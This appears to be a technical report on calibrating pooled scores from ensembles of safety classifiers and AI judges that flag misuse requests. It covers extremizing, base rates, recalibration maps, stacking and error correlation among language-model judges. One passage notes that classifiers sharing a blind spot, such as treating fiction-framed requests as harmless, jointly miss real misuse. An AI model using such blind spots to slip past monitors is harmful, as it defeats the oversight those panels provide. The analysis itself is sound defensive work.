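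Some ensembles remain poorly calibrated because their members don't disagree enough. Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained networks without weight decay, a penalty that limits overfitting. The news networks had an average ECE of 10.3%, and combining them in an ensemble reduced it to 2.9%. The graph networks averaged 14.3%, but their ensemble still had an ECE of 10.5%, presumably because its members shared most of their confident errors.

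In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) trained three networks to outline brain tumours in MRI scans. Each network estimates the probability that a point in the scan belongs to the tumour, so the deviation identity applies directly. On 271 held-out cases, the ECE for the whole tumour was 6.9% for a single network and 5.9% for the average of three. The ECE for two smaller regions also fell by about one percentage point. The average was still overconfident, since all its reliability curves stayed below the diagonal.

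### Copies of one network and models from different developers

The networks within each of these ensembles usually differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They have nearly the same accuracy and overconfidence, so their average deviation is close to that of any one network. They disagree because of chance variation in training, which more data can reduce. McAfee and Barnes trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño from simulated climate data, and the networks disagreed less when the training data covered a longer period.

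Judges from different developers vary in architecture, training data and how readily they express high confidence. They can therefore disagree in more ways than copies can, but they may also learn the same mistakes from overlapping data. A team can't use the results for deep ensembles to predict whether a panel of such judges will be overconfident. The identity still holds, but the team has to measure both of its terms on the actual panel.

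D can be large even when the judges always agree on the verdict. Suppose two judges always reach the same verdict and are right 80% of the time, but one is always 95% confident and the other 60%. Their deviations are 0.135 and −0.04, for an average of 0.0475. Their difference in confidence makes 2D equal to 0.06125, so the pool's deviation is about −0.014. The pool's confidence of 0.775 is close to the accuracy of 80% only because the judges' biases happen to offset each other. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so the second judge adds no information about which requests are misuse.

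Differences in confidence can also change the panel's verdict. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) notes that overconfident models may dominate a simple average. If one judge gives a request 0.95 and two others give it 0.4, the average is 0.58, which is above 0.5 even though two of the three judges scored the request below 0.5.

Differences in accuracy cause a further problem, which Wu and Gales observed when they combined their four architectures. They first recalibrated each architecture's ten-network average, then averaged the four results with equal weights. The LeNet average was right on 49% of the images and the other three on 81% to 83%, so the mean accuracy was 74%. Since each was nearly calibrated, the combination's average confidence could not be much higher than 74%. The combination was right on 83% of the images, because LeNet's weak predictions rarely changed the answer the others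 gave. It was therefore underconfident, with an ECE of 12.2%. Leaving LeNet out reduced the ECE to 1.9% and slightly increased the accuracy.

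## How shared evidence and base rates change the correction

When three classifiers score a request 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the best estimate of the probability of misuse is the fraction of requests with exactly those three scores that are misuse, written P(Y = 1 | p₁, p₂, p₃). No other estimate based on these scores does better in expectation under a proper scoring rule. This estimate can be above or below the average of the three scores, depending on the base rate and how much evidence the classifiers share.

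### What the scores alone leave open

Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, studied the ideal combined probability when experts start with the same beliefs as the decision maker and differ only in what they have learned since. The decision maker regards such experts as calibrated, so the ideal combined probability must average 0.7 over all the cases that one expert scores 0.7.

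Even when two classifiers are calibrated, their scores alone don't determine how to correct the average. Suppose each classifier outputs either 0.4 or 0.6, and all four combinations are equally common. At one service, 70% of requests are misuse when both classifiers score 0.6, 30% when both score 0.4, and 50% when the scores differ. At another service, the corresponding figures are 40%, 0% and 80%. Both classifiers are calibrated at both services, and their unlabelled scores have the same distribution, but an average of 0.6 should be corrected to 0.7 at the first service and 0.4 at the second.

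*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) gives an example with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once, so each puts the probability that it is two-headed at 2/3. Although their forecasts are the same in both cases, the ideal combined probability is 2/3 if they watched the same flip and 4/5 if they watched different flips.

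Dawid and colleagues find that, for scores that vary continuously, the joint distribution of two calibrated experts' scores is always compatible with a combination rule that outputs only 0 and 1. So without labels, a team can't rule out that the two scores together determine the outcome in every case. To rule that out, it needs either labelled cases or an assumption about where the scores came from.

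### Private and shared observations

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) makes that assumption explicit. Its model has a single sequence of data points. Each member sees a private part of the sequence and a part shared by all members. The event depends on one further point that nobody has seen, and the decision maker sees only the members' probabilities. The data points are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Their distribution depends on an unknown quantity θ, and they are independent once θ is known.

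For example, suppose that before any requests are seen, the share of an account's requests that are misuse is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The base rate is then 1/2. A member that has seen n of the account's requests, t of them misuse, gives a probability of (t + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one is misuse. This is the beta/Bernoulli model with a uniform prior. Two members have each seen two requests, both misuse, so each reports 3/4. If they saw four different requests, the combined evidence is four out of four and the ideal answer is 5/6. If they had one request in common, the evidence is three out of three and the ideal answer is 4/5. If they saw the same two requests, the second member adds no evidence and the ideal answer stays at 3/4.

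| Members' reports | Average | Ideal, nothing shared | Ideal, one request shared | Ideal, both shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 and 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 3/4 and 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.67 | 0.60 | Cannot occur |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the second row, sharing one request reverses the correction. The member reporting 3/4 saw two cases of misuse, so the shared request must have been misuse and the other member's private request harmless. Two of the three requests were therefore misuse, which makes the ideal answer 0.60, closer to the base rate than the average is. The average gives the shared request twice the weight of each private one, while the ideal answer weights all three equally.

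In the third row, the members share one request and both report 1/2. Their full evidence would justify 0.4 if the shared request was misuse and 0.6 if it was harmless, but the scores don't show which it was. The two cases are equally likely, so the best estimate from the scores alone is 0.5.

When k members each have n private observations and share none, the ideal answer is

p₀ + c(p̄ − p₀), where c = k(n + 2)/(kn + 2),

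p₀ is the base rate and p̄ is the average. In the example c is 4/3, which is also what the slope formula 1 + D / Var(p) gives. Because c is always greater than 1, the average always needs extremizing in this case. Lichtendahl and colleagues explain that every member's probability gives some weight to the prior, but the combined evidence needs that weight only once. Written as a weighted sum, the ideal answer puts 2/3 on each member and −1/3 on the base rate. This fits a result of Dawid and colleagues, who proved that a linear pool can't be the ideal answer if all its weights are positive.

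The correction can be negligible when each of the two members has seen many requests. With 100 requests each, the slope c is only 1.01, because both can already estimate the account's rate well. Shared evidence also shrinks the correction. If each member sees two requests and one of them is common to both, c falls from 1.33 to 1.14, and a third of all cases need anti-extremizing.

### Separate evidence is not conditional independence

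Many formulas for combining probabilities assume conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is known, one member's score gives no further information about another's. Bayes' rule then multiplies the members' odds and divides by the base-rate odds once for every member after the first. In the coin example, the assumption holds when the forecasters see different flips. Each forecaster's odds are 2 and the base-rate odds are 1, so the combined odds are 4 and the probability is 4/5.

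The account example doesn't satisfy it, even when the members have seen entirely different requests, because their observations all depend on the account's misuse rate. Even if we know the next request is misuse, learning that one member saw two cases of misuse makes it more likely that the other did too. Multiplying the odds would give 3 × 3 = 9, or a probability of 0.9, but the right answer is 5/6. So training two classifiers on different data isn't enough to justify multiplying their odds.

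### Rare harms

The base rate in these examples was one half, but most harms that safety classifiers are built to detect are much rarer. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 requests, or 1%, are misuse, and that two calibrated classifiers both score a particular request 10%. Suppose also that each classifier gives that score to 5,000 requests, of which 500 are misuse and 4,500 are harmless.

If the classifiers are conditionally independent, both give 10% to 250 misuse requests, a quarter of the total, and to about 205 harmless ones, so 55% of the requests that both score at 10% are misuse. The odds calculation gives the same result: (1/9 × 1/9) ÷ (1/99) = 1.22, and odds of 1.22 are a probability of 55%. If the second classifier is a copy of the first, both give 10% to the same 5,000 requests, and the correct probability is still 10%.

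A popular way to extremize goes in the wrong direction here. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, raise the odds of the average to a power a:

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

Raising the odds to a power a greater than 1 moves every probability away from one half. Both classifiers give the request a 10% probability of misuse, ten times the base rate of 1%. With a = 2, the odds of 1/9 become 1/81, and the probability falls to 1.2%, barely above the base rate. With a = 2.43, one of the values that Baron and colleagues fitted to human forecasts, it falls to 0.5%, below the base rate.

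Satopää and Ungar avoid this problem by measuring from the average outcome, which for a yes/no event is the base rate, and Lichtendahl and colleagues do the same. On the log-odds scale, a correction of this kind is

l₀ + a × (average of lᵢ − l₀),

where l₀ is the log odds of the base rate and lᵢ is that of member i. With two classifiers at 10%, a = 2 gives 55%, as under conditional independence, and a = 1 gives 10%, as with a copy. A value of 1.5 gives 27%.

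*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2024) uses a map that multiplies the log odds by a slope and adds an intercept. With a slope of 2 and an intercept of 4.6, the map turns 10% into 55%. With the same slope and no intercept, it squares the odds, which turns 10% into 1.2%.

Partial overlap falls between the two extremes. *Combining expert probabilities using the product of odds* represents it with the probability that the members' common evidence alone would justify. If their remaining evidence is conditionally independent, the odds at that probability replace the base-rate odds. For example, if the common evidence alone would put the request at 5%, two scores of 10% combine to 19%. However, this probability is usually unknown.

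Another way to describe overlap is to ask how many independent members a panel is worth. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, showed that m dependent experts are worth k independent ones, where k is at most m. In a more general model by Lichtendahl and colleagues, the members' evidence is normally distributed, and every pair has correlation ρ. The weights on k equally informed members then add up to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, three members count as 1.5, and no number of members counts as more than 2. (This is a correlation between the members' evidence, not between their errors.)

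### Logarithmic pooling

Logarithmic pooling averages the members' log odds instead of their probabilities and converts the result back to a probability. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, favour it for calibrated experts because it gives confident forecasts more weight. For forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, it gives about 3%, while the linear pool gives 25%. They reason that a calibrated 0.1% forecast reflects strong evidence, while a 50% forecast reflects no evidence either way.

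That reasoning depends on the base rate. If half of all cases are positive, a score of 50% is uninformative. But if only 1% are positive, the same score is strong evidence of misuse, and the two scores combine to 9% under conditional independence.

Logarithmic pooling also gives the same result whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose two classifiers score a request 0.1 and 0.5, and the account's history then triples the odds of misuse. Updating the individual scores gives 0.25 and 0.75, and their logarithmic pool is 0.5. Pooling first gives 0.25, and tripling its odds also gives 0.5. Linear pooling gives 0.5 when updating comes first and 0.56 when pooling comes first.

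Logarithmic pooling doesn't extremize, because its weights add up to one. Two scores of 10% still combine to 10%, however independent the classifiers are, so switching from linear to logarithmic pooling doesn't remove the need for a correction.

### When anti-extremizing is right

Shared evidence is one reason to anti-extremize, as in the account example. Another is bracketing, Lichtendahl and colleagues' term for when the members' scores fall on opposite sides of the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 1%, and one classifier scores a request 10% while another scores it 0.1%. Under conditional independence, the two scores almost cancel out, and the correct probability is 1.1%. Their average is 5%, so it should be lowered even though the classifiers share no evidence.

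Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their approach on about a million home loans that Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, acquired in 2007 and about 73,000 used cars bought by the retailer Carvana. The base rates were 8.5% for loan defaults and 12.3% for defective cars. They trained three models on each dataset (a logistic regression, a random forest and the boosted-tree method XGBoost) and combined their predictions for cases held out of training. They then fitted an ensemble that includes the base rate and gives each model its own weight. The table shows log loss on held-out data, where lower is better.

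| Method | Loan defaults | Defective cars |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost alone | 0.2337 | 0.2946 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.2347 | 0.2966 |
| Average with fitted weights | 0.2330 | 0.2932 |
| The same with a beta curve | 0.2359 | 0.2953 |
| Fitted ensemble | 0.2327 | 0.2925 |

The fitted ensemble extremized the equal-weight average in 79.6% of the loan forecasts and 81.3% of the car forecasts, and anti-extremized it in the rest. These percentages reflect both the weights and any extremizing, because an ensemble that relies mainly on XGBoost will differ from the equal-weight average even if it doesn't extremize anything. Fitting the weights accounts for most of the ensemble's improvement, 0.0017 of the 0.0020 on loans and 0.0034 of the 0.0041 on cars. Ranjan and Gneiting's beta curve made the weighted average worse on both datasets.

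The published version of the paper, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, covers more datasets and finds a much wider range, with the ensemble anti-extremizing in 18% to 73% of cases. It anti-extremized much more often when the scores bracketed the base rate. A team that knows the base rate can check for bracketing without labels, but bracketing is only an indicator, and a map that takes only the average as input can't use it.

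### What the case for extremizing assumes

Much of the case for extremizing comes from research on human forecasters, and the assumptions vary from paper to paper. Wallsten and Diederich (2001), in *Understanding pooled subjective probability estimates*, assume that the forecasters' underlying judgments are pairwise conditionally independent. With enough judgments, the average then separates true events from false ones perfectly. If judges average 0.6 on misuse requests and 0.4 on harmless ones, a very large panel's average will be close to one of those values, and the recalibration map should send 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 0. In simulations, dependence mainly affected how quickly the average approached this limit. But if every pair of judges has the same positive correlation, some variation remains in the average however many judges are added.

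Baron and colleagues give two reasons to extremize. One is random error near the ends of the scale. If the best estimate is 0.9, a forecaster can be too high by at most 0.1 but too low by as much as 0.9, so errors pull the mean, but not the median, toward the middle. The other is that forecasters know they are missing information and give less extreme estimates as a result, which affects both the mean and the median.

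They tested this on 80 questions about international events from a study with about 2,000 forecasters. The best exponent for the mean was 2.43 among self-rated experts and 3.08 among non-experts. For the median, the best exponents were 1.78 and 2.34, respectively. Both differences fit the explanation, since experts should move their forecasts less toward 50% and the median needs no correction for random error. For the non-experts' mean, extremizing lowered the Brier score from 0.196 to 0.139.

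The argument assumes that the forecasters have different information, though not that they are fully independent, and that their errors are equally likely to fall above or below the best estimate. Baron and colleagues call this plausible but acknowledge that it could be wrong. They also left out of their analysis a question that seemed misleading, on which the mean forecast was on the wrong side of one half. Extremizing does the most damage on such questions. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by some of the same researchers, models bias separately from information and noise.

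In 2014, Satopää and co-authors proposed averaging forecasters' log odds and multiplying the average by a fitted factor. Their model treats each forecaster's log odds as an independent noisy reading of one underlying value. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* notes that the method did well on geopolitical questions but warns that the factor gives the analyst an extra degree of freedom.

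The 2016 paper by Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar criticizes treating forecasts as independent noisy readings and proposes a model in which calibrated forecasters use partly overlapping evidence and the base rate is one half. The less their evidence overlaps, the more extremizing the average needs. One can use the model to estimate the overlap from the forecasts for a single event, partly by taking similar forecasts as a sign of shared evidence.

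| Result or method | What it assumes about the members | Reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem | Calibrated; any dependence | Base rate |
| Dawid and colleagues' ideal answer | Calibrated, with a common prior; any dependence | Base rate |
| Multiplying odds | Calibrated and conditionally independent | Base rate |
| Wallsten and Diederich | Underlying judgments conditionally independent in pairs | None needed |
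| Baron and colleagues | Different information; errors equally likely on either side | One half |
| Log-odds method of 2014 | Independent errors around one value | One half |
| Satopää and colleagues, 2016 | Calibrated; overlap allowed and modelled | One half |
| Lichtendahl and colleagues' private/shared model | Calibrated; exchangeable data points, some of them shared | Base rate |
| Neyman and Roughgarden | Calibrated; any dependence | None; learns weights but doesn't extremize |

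### Shared training data and shared false beliefs

Overlapping training data resembles the shared part of Lichtendahl and colleagues' sequence. If two guard models learned from mostly the same labelled examples, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models trained on separate examples. Wang and colleagues note that forecasts usually come from similar methods and overlapping information, so their errors rarely cancel out.

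The comparison is loose because two models that score a request receive the same text. In Satopää and colleagues' framework, a forecaster's information is the information it uses, so two models can still differ if one relies on the wording of a request and the other on its apparent purpose. A team can't determine how much two models' evidence about a particular request overlaps from the amount of training data they share.

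A more serious difference is that a shared observation in these models is always true, and every member interprets it correctly. In the account example, two reports of 3/4 justify a probability of at least 3/4 and at most 5/6, depending on the overlap. Training data, however, contains mistakes. If annotators labelled ordinary questions about network security as attempts at hacking, every classifier trained on those labels may learn to score such questions highly. The classifiers then agree because they learned the same mistake, and the right probability can be lower than all of their scores.

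The earlier example with a 1% base rate shows how much this matters. Each classifier still assigns a 10% probability of misuse to 500 of the 1,000 misuse requests and 4,500 of the 99,000 harmless ones, and the two still detect misuse independently. But now both classifiers misread one kind of harmless request and score every request of that kind 10%. Their scores on the remaining harmless requests are independent.

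| Harmless requests that both misread | Share of misuse when both score 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 11% |
| 4,500 | 5% |

If both classifiers make the same mistake on 1,000 requests, or 1% of traffic, the correct probability falls from 55% to 18%. In the last row, all the false alarms are shared, and a request that both classifiers score 10% is less than 10% likely to be misuse. Yet in every row, 10% of the requests that each classifier scores 10% are misuse, so checking each classifier's calibration separately wouldn't reveal the shared mistakes.

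Models can also make the same mistake. If they all learned that requests framed as fiction are harmless, each gives a low score to a real attempt at misuse framed that way, and extremizing lowers the pooled score further. Estimating overlap from similar forecasts would reduce the extremizing, because this method treats agreement as a sign of shared evidence, but the pooled score would stay near the models' mistaken value. To find such errors, the team needs labels for requests on which the models agree, including those they all scored as safe.

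## Fitting a recalibration map to the pooled score

The theory describes the likely error in a pooled score, but a team still needs labelled cases to fit the curve that corrects it. Fitting it takes four steps.

1. Split the labelled cases into a fitting set and a test set, leaving out any case that a member saw in training.
2. Compute the pooled score for every case, with the same members and weights as in deployment.
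3. Choose a family of curves and find the one with the lowest average log loss, or another proper score, on the fitting set.
4. Compare the proper score with and without the map on the test set, and keep the map only if it helps.

The exclusion in step 1 matters because models do better on examples they were trained on, so a map fitted to those examples would be too extreme. Rahaman and Thiery fitted the map on the training images and found that this did not improve calibration.

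If labels are scarce, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest cross-fitting as an alternative to a fixed split. This means dividing the cases into, say, five parts, fitting the map on four, testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until every part has been the test set. It also helps to keep the share of positives the same in every part, as *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) did when comparing calibration methods on 30 datasets.

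### The maps and the errors they fix

In the earlier example of 1,000 invented requests, 5% of those with a pooled score of 0.1 were misuse, as were 40% of those at 0.3 and 85% of those at 0.7. The table shows how the standard maps change these scores when fitted to all 1,000 requests.

| Map | 0.1 becomes | 0.3 becomes | 0.7 becomes | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.338 |
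| Temperature scaling | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.330 |
| Platt scaling | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.318 |
| Beta calibration | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.316 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.316 |

**Temperature scaling** multiplies the log odds by one number. If p is the pooled score and q the recalibrated one,

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a ln(p / (1 − p)).

The temperature is 1/a. A slope a above 1 moves all scores away from one half, and a slope below 1 moves them closer. This can correct scores that are too close to one half or too far from it, but not scores that are all too high or all too low. In the example, the best slope is 1.25, which lowers a score of 0.3 to 0.26, although that score should rise to 0.40.

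**Platt scaling** adds an intercept:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a ln(p / (1 − p)) + c.

This is the slope-and-intercept map that Guthrie and Franck use. They explain that the intercept shifts the average prediction to match the observed share of positives, while the slope spreads the predictions out or pulls them together. Here the fitted slope is 1.61 and the intercept is 0.75. The map leaves a score of 0.23 unchanged and moves the others away from it. This pivot is close to the base rate of 0.2, though nobody had to specify it.

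Some software applies Platt scaling to the probability itself instead of its log odds, because the method was designed for classifiers whose scores are not probabilities. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out that this version can't leave an already calibrated score unchanged. For example, if its curve is chosen to follow the diagonal as closely as possible around 0.5, it turns 0.01 into 0.12, which would be a serious error for a rare harm.

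**Beta calibration** gives the two ends of the scale separate slopes:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c, with a and b not negative.

The correction to low scores depends mostly on a, and the correction to high scores mostly on b, so the method can extremize at one end and anti-extremize at the other. As *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes, setting a = b gives Platt scaling, and also setting c = 0 gives temperature scaling. In the example, a is 2.25, b is 0.28 and c is 2.20, which matches all three observed shares. Three parameters can usually match three points, so the match is only weak evidence for the curve. The curve would lower a score of 0.99 to 0.97, but no request in the example scored above 0.7, so nothing in the data supports that correction.

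**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the curve never falls as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and finds the non-decreasing values θᵢ that minimize Σ(θᵢ − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is the label. Whenever a group of cases has a lower share of positives than the group just below it in score, the algorithm merges the two and assigns every case in the merged group that group's share of positives.

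Merging can hide a real pattern. At one of the two invented services discussed earlier, 80% of requests with an average of 0.5 were misuse, but only 40% of those with an average of 0.6 were. The first group was twice as large, so isotonic regression would assign 0.67 to both. The other maps in the table could not reproduce the pattern either, because none of them ever decreases as the average rises.

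*CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of calibration methods, covers all four of these and many variants. One variant, Venn–Abers calibration, runs isotonic regression twice for each new case, once treating the case as positive and once as negative, and reports both resulting probabilities. A wide gap between them indicates that few labelled cases had similar scores. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado caution that the method's formal guarantee applies to the pair and may not hold for a single probability derived from it.

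### The beta-transformed linear pool

Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a map specifically for averages, which fits the members' weights and the curve together:

q = B(w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ; α, β).

B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. With α = β = 1 it is the diagonal, and the result is an ordinary linear pool. If α and β are equal and above 1, the curve moves scores away from one half, and if they are equal and below 1, it moves them toward it. Unequal values shift the pivot. (Beta calibration has a similar name but a different formula, which comes from the ratio of two beta densities.)

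In Ranjan and Gneiting's simulation of two forecasters with separate evidence, the fitted parameter was 9.55. Setting both α and β to that value turns a pooled score of 0.7 into 0.96. That is higher than the 0.93 that two forecasts of 0.7 would justify, because the curve is also fitted to pairs such as 0.9 and 0.5, which also average 0.7 but justify 0.965.

The correction is much milder when forecasters share evidence. Gneiting and Ranjan simulated three forecasters who each had one private piece of evidence and one piece that all three shared. The forecasts were whole distributions, so they applied the curve to cumulative probabilities. Fitting it to 500 cases gave an α of 1.49 and a β of 1.44. With both parameters at 1.5, the curve raises 0.7 only to 0.75.

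They also proved that, for continuous quantities, the beta curve can correct an average that is too spread out or too narrow. Adjusting the weights of a linear pool can't do this, because if every member's distribution is too wide, every weighted average of them is too wide as well.

Ranjan and Gneiting also applied the method to real probability-of-rain forecasts for 29 US cities, combining statistical forecasts with those of the National Weather Service. Gneiting and Ranjan cite that work as empirical evidence that nonlinear combinations can outperform linear ones. The earlier results on loans and used cars show that they don't always do so.

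### Before pooling, after pooling, or both

A team could calibrate each member, the average, or both. Calibrating only the members can't be enough, because an average of calibrated members that disagree is underconfident. The table extends the CIFAR-100 results described earlier with those Rahaman and Thiery got by calibrating after averaging.

| Method | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average without calibration | 5.9% | 0.782 |
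| Calibrate each network, then average | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Average, then calibrate | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Calibrating after averaging gave the best results. Rahaman and Thiery also tried a joint method, which gives every network the same temperature, chosen to minimize the loss of their averaged prediction. This method performed about as well and left the individual networks slightly overconfident.

The key choice is therefore whether to score the average or the members during fitting. Wu and Gales gave each network its own temperature before averaging, but tuned the temperatures for the ensemble. For LeNet, this lowered the ensemble's ECE from 11.6% to 3.2%, while a single temperature applied after averaging lowered it to 2.2%. For the Wide ResNet, both methods lowered ECE from 3.2% to between 1.8% and 1.9%.

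Calibrating members before pooling can change the order of the cases, which a map on the average can't do. Suppose two classifiers score two requests as follows, and the first is so overconfident that calibration halves its log odds.

| Request | First classifier | Second classifier | Average | First classifier, calibrated | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
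| Y | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Request X ranks above Y only because the first classifier gives scores that are too extreme, and calibrating that classifier puts Y first. In Wu and Gales's experiments, the same effect slightly changed which answers the ensembles chose. The LeNet ensemble's accuracy fell from 49.20% to 49.17% when they scaled the networks before averaging, and stayed at 49.20% when they scaled the average.

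Calibrating both before and after pooling makes most sense for a panel of unlike models, where one member's exaggerated probabilities could otherwise dominate the ranking. Wu and Gales did this with their four architectures. This time they combined the calibrated averages using fitted weights (LeNet received only 0.02) and then calibrated the combination. The last step lowered the ECE from 2.2% to 1.2%.

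The two rounds of fitting should use different cases or rely on cross-fitting. Otherwise the members will look better calibrated on the second round's cases than they will be on new ones. The theorem also gives a rough check on the second round. If the members are calibrated, the map for their average should be steeper than the diagonal overall. A flatter map suggests that the members are miscalibrated on those cases or that the sample is too small.

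### Thresholds and rankings stay the same

Many systems only compare the pooled score with a threshold. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that if a recalibration map never decreases, any threshold on the recalibrated score selects the same cases as some threshold on the original score, apart from ties. The ROC curve therefore doesn't change.

In the example, blocking every request with a recalibrated score of at least 0.8 blocks exactly those with a pooled score of 0.7. A team that tunes its threshold on labelled data, perhaps to keep false alarms below 2%, would find the same cut-off without the map, so it gains nothing from recalibration. Recalibration does help a team that derives its threshold from the relative harm of false alarms and misses, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 0.8.

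*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) notes that Platt scaling and beta calibration preserve the ranking, while isotonic regression can disrupt it when the calibration set is small. If isotonic regression gives 400 transcripts the same probability and reviewers have time for only 100, they can't use that probability to choose among them, but they can still rank them by the original score.

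Some maps can change the order of the scores. Wu and Gales also divided the confidence scale into six regions and gave each its own temperature, which lowered the Wide ResNet ensemble's ECE further, to 1.2%. Using separate temperatures can handle scores that need opposite corrections in different ranges, but the curve can jump at the boundaries. If a yes/no score's log odds were doubled for scores below 0.8 and halved for scores above it, 0.79 would become 0.93 and 0.81 would become 0.67.

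### What averaging discards

Suppose two classifiers score requests for misuse, and their average is 0.7 only when one gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.5. Of these requests, 85% are misuse when the first classifier gives the 0.9, and 55% are when the second does. The two cases are equally common, so the best estimate a map on the average can give for both is 0.7. A team with a blocking threshold of 0.8 would therefore let all of these requests through, though it could block the first group if it used the separate scores.

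Charpentier and Fernandes Machado express this loss as one part of a sum. For the Brier score,

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)],

where S is the score, C is the share of positives among cases with that score, and Q is the share given more detailed information. The first term is miscalibration, the second is the information that the score has lost, and the third is the uncertainty that remains even with the detailed information. Recalibration can reduce only the first term. When they recalibrated models on simulated data, that term fell almost to zero and the second hardly changed.

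For the two classifiers, the detailed information in the formula is their separate scores. Among the requests that average 0.7, 70% are misuse, so the first term is zero. The second term is the variance of 0.85 and 0.55 around 0.7, which is 0.0225, and the third is 0.1875. Using the separate scores would therefore lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.1875.

Stacking does this by fitting a model to all the members' scores instead of their average. A common version is a logistic regression on their log odds:

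ln(q / (1 − q)) = c + b₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + bₖ ln(pₖ / (1 − pₖ)).

The weights need not add up to one, so the model can extremize, and a weight can be negative if a member mostly repeats evidence that others have. Multiplying the members' odds under conditional independence is the special case in which every weight is 1 and c is −(k − 1) times the log odds of the base rate. Stacking can learn from the labels how far to depart from that case. But in this form it can't represent some patterns, such as a member whose disagreement matters only when another member is confident.

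Stacking also has to fit k + 1 parameters from labeled data, while Platt scaling of the average fits only two. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stacked a logistic regression and a random forest on the German credit data, which cover 1,000 loan applicants. Over 100 random splits, the stacked model's mean log loss was 0.504, against 0.496 for the plain average. The information that stacking could in principle recover was evidently too little, or too hard to learn from that sample, to make up for the extra fitting.

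### Small samples

Recalibrating the average on the same credit data did more harm. The rise in log loss from 0.52 to 0.75 mentioned earlier came from a single, unusually bad split, but the mean log loss over the 100 splits also rose, from 0.496 to 0.601. The map improved the logistic regression on that single split but made it worse on average, raising its mean log loss from 0.565 to 0.640.

The average's Brier score varied only from 0.165 to 0.171 over those splits. This contrast suggests a few very confident errors, which isotonic regression, their standard map, can easily produce. If the 15 lowest-scoring cases in the fitting set are all negative, the map assigns a probability of zero to that whole range. The Brier penalty for a later positive case in that range is at most 1, but the log loss is infinite, or very large if the software keeps probabilities slightly above zero.

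Guthrie and Franck judge whether the labels support any correction by comparing Platt scaling with leaving the scores alone, starting from even odds. The log odds in favour of Platt scaling are approximately the reduction in total log loss on the n fitting cases, minus ln n. For the 1,000 invented requests this is 20.0 − 6.9 = 13.1, so the uncorrected score is almost certainly miscalibrated. With 200 requests and the same shares of misuse, it is 4.0 − 5.3 = −1.3, so the probability that the score is calibrated is 78%. For an average of calibrated members that disagree, even odds overstate the chance that the uncorrected score is calibrated, because the theorem already shows that it is not.

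The size of the correction can remain uncertain even when forecasts look well calibrated. Guthrie and Franck studied predicted probabilities of a home-team win in professional ice hockey, which ranged from 26% to 78%. They could stretch this range to 10% to 91% and still find a 95% probability that the predictions were calibrated.

A map with one parameter is often safer when labels are few. Rahaman and Thiery had 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and set aside 50 of them to fit a single temperature to the averaged predictions of 30 networks. The ECE fell from 13.9% without calibration to an average of 3.3%, though the result varied considerably with the choice of the 50 images. Versions of temperature scaling with separate parameters for each class overfitted such small sets.

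## How often AI judges make the same errors

Whether a panel of judges is overconfident depends partly on how often its members are wrong about the same cases. Kohli measured this for nine language models from seven families: two from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba. On the main task, the average error correlation between two judges was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth only about two independent ones.

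### Nine judges on four tasks

In the main task, MNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items with 100 human labels each and counted a judge as right if it chose the most common label. SNLI is the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, which also has 100 human labels per item, the judge decides which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations. In RewardBench, the judge decides which of two answers to a prompt is better, and the benchmark supplies the correct choice.

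| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
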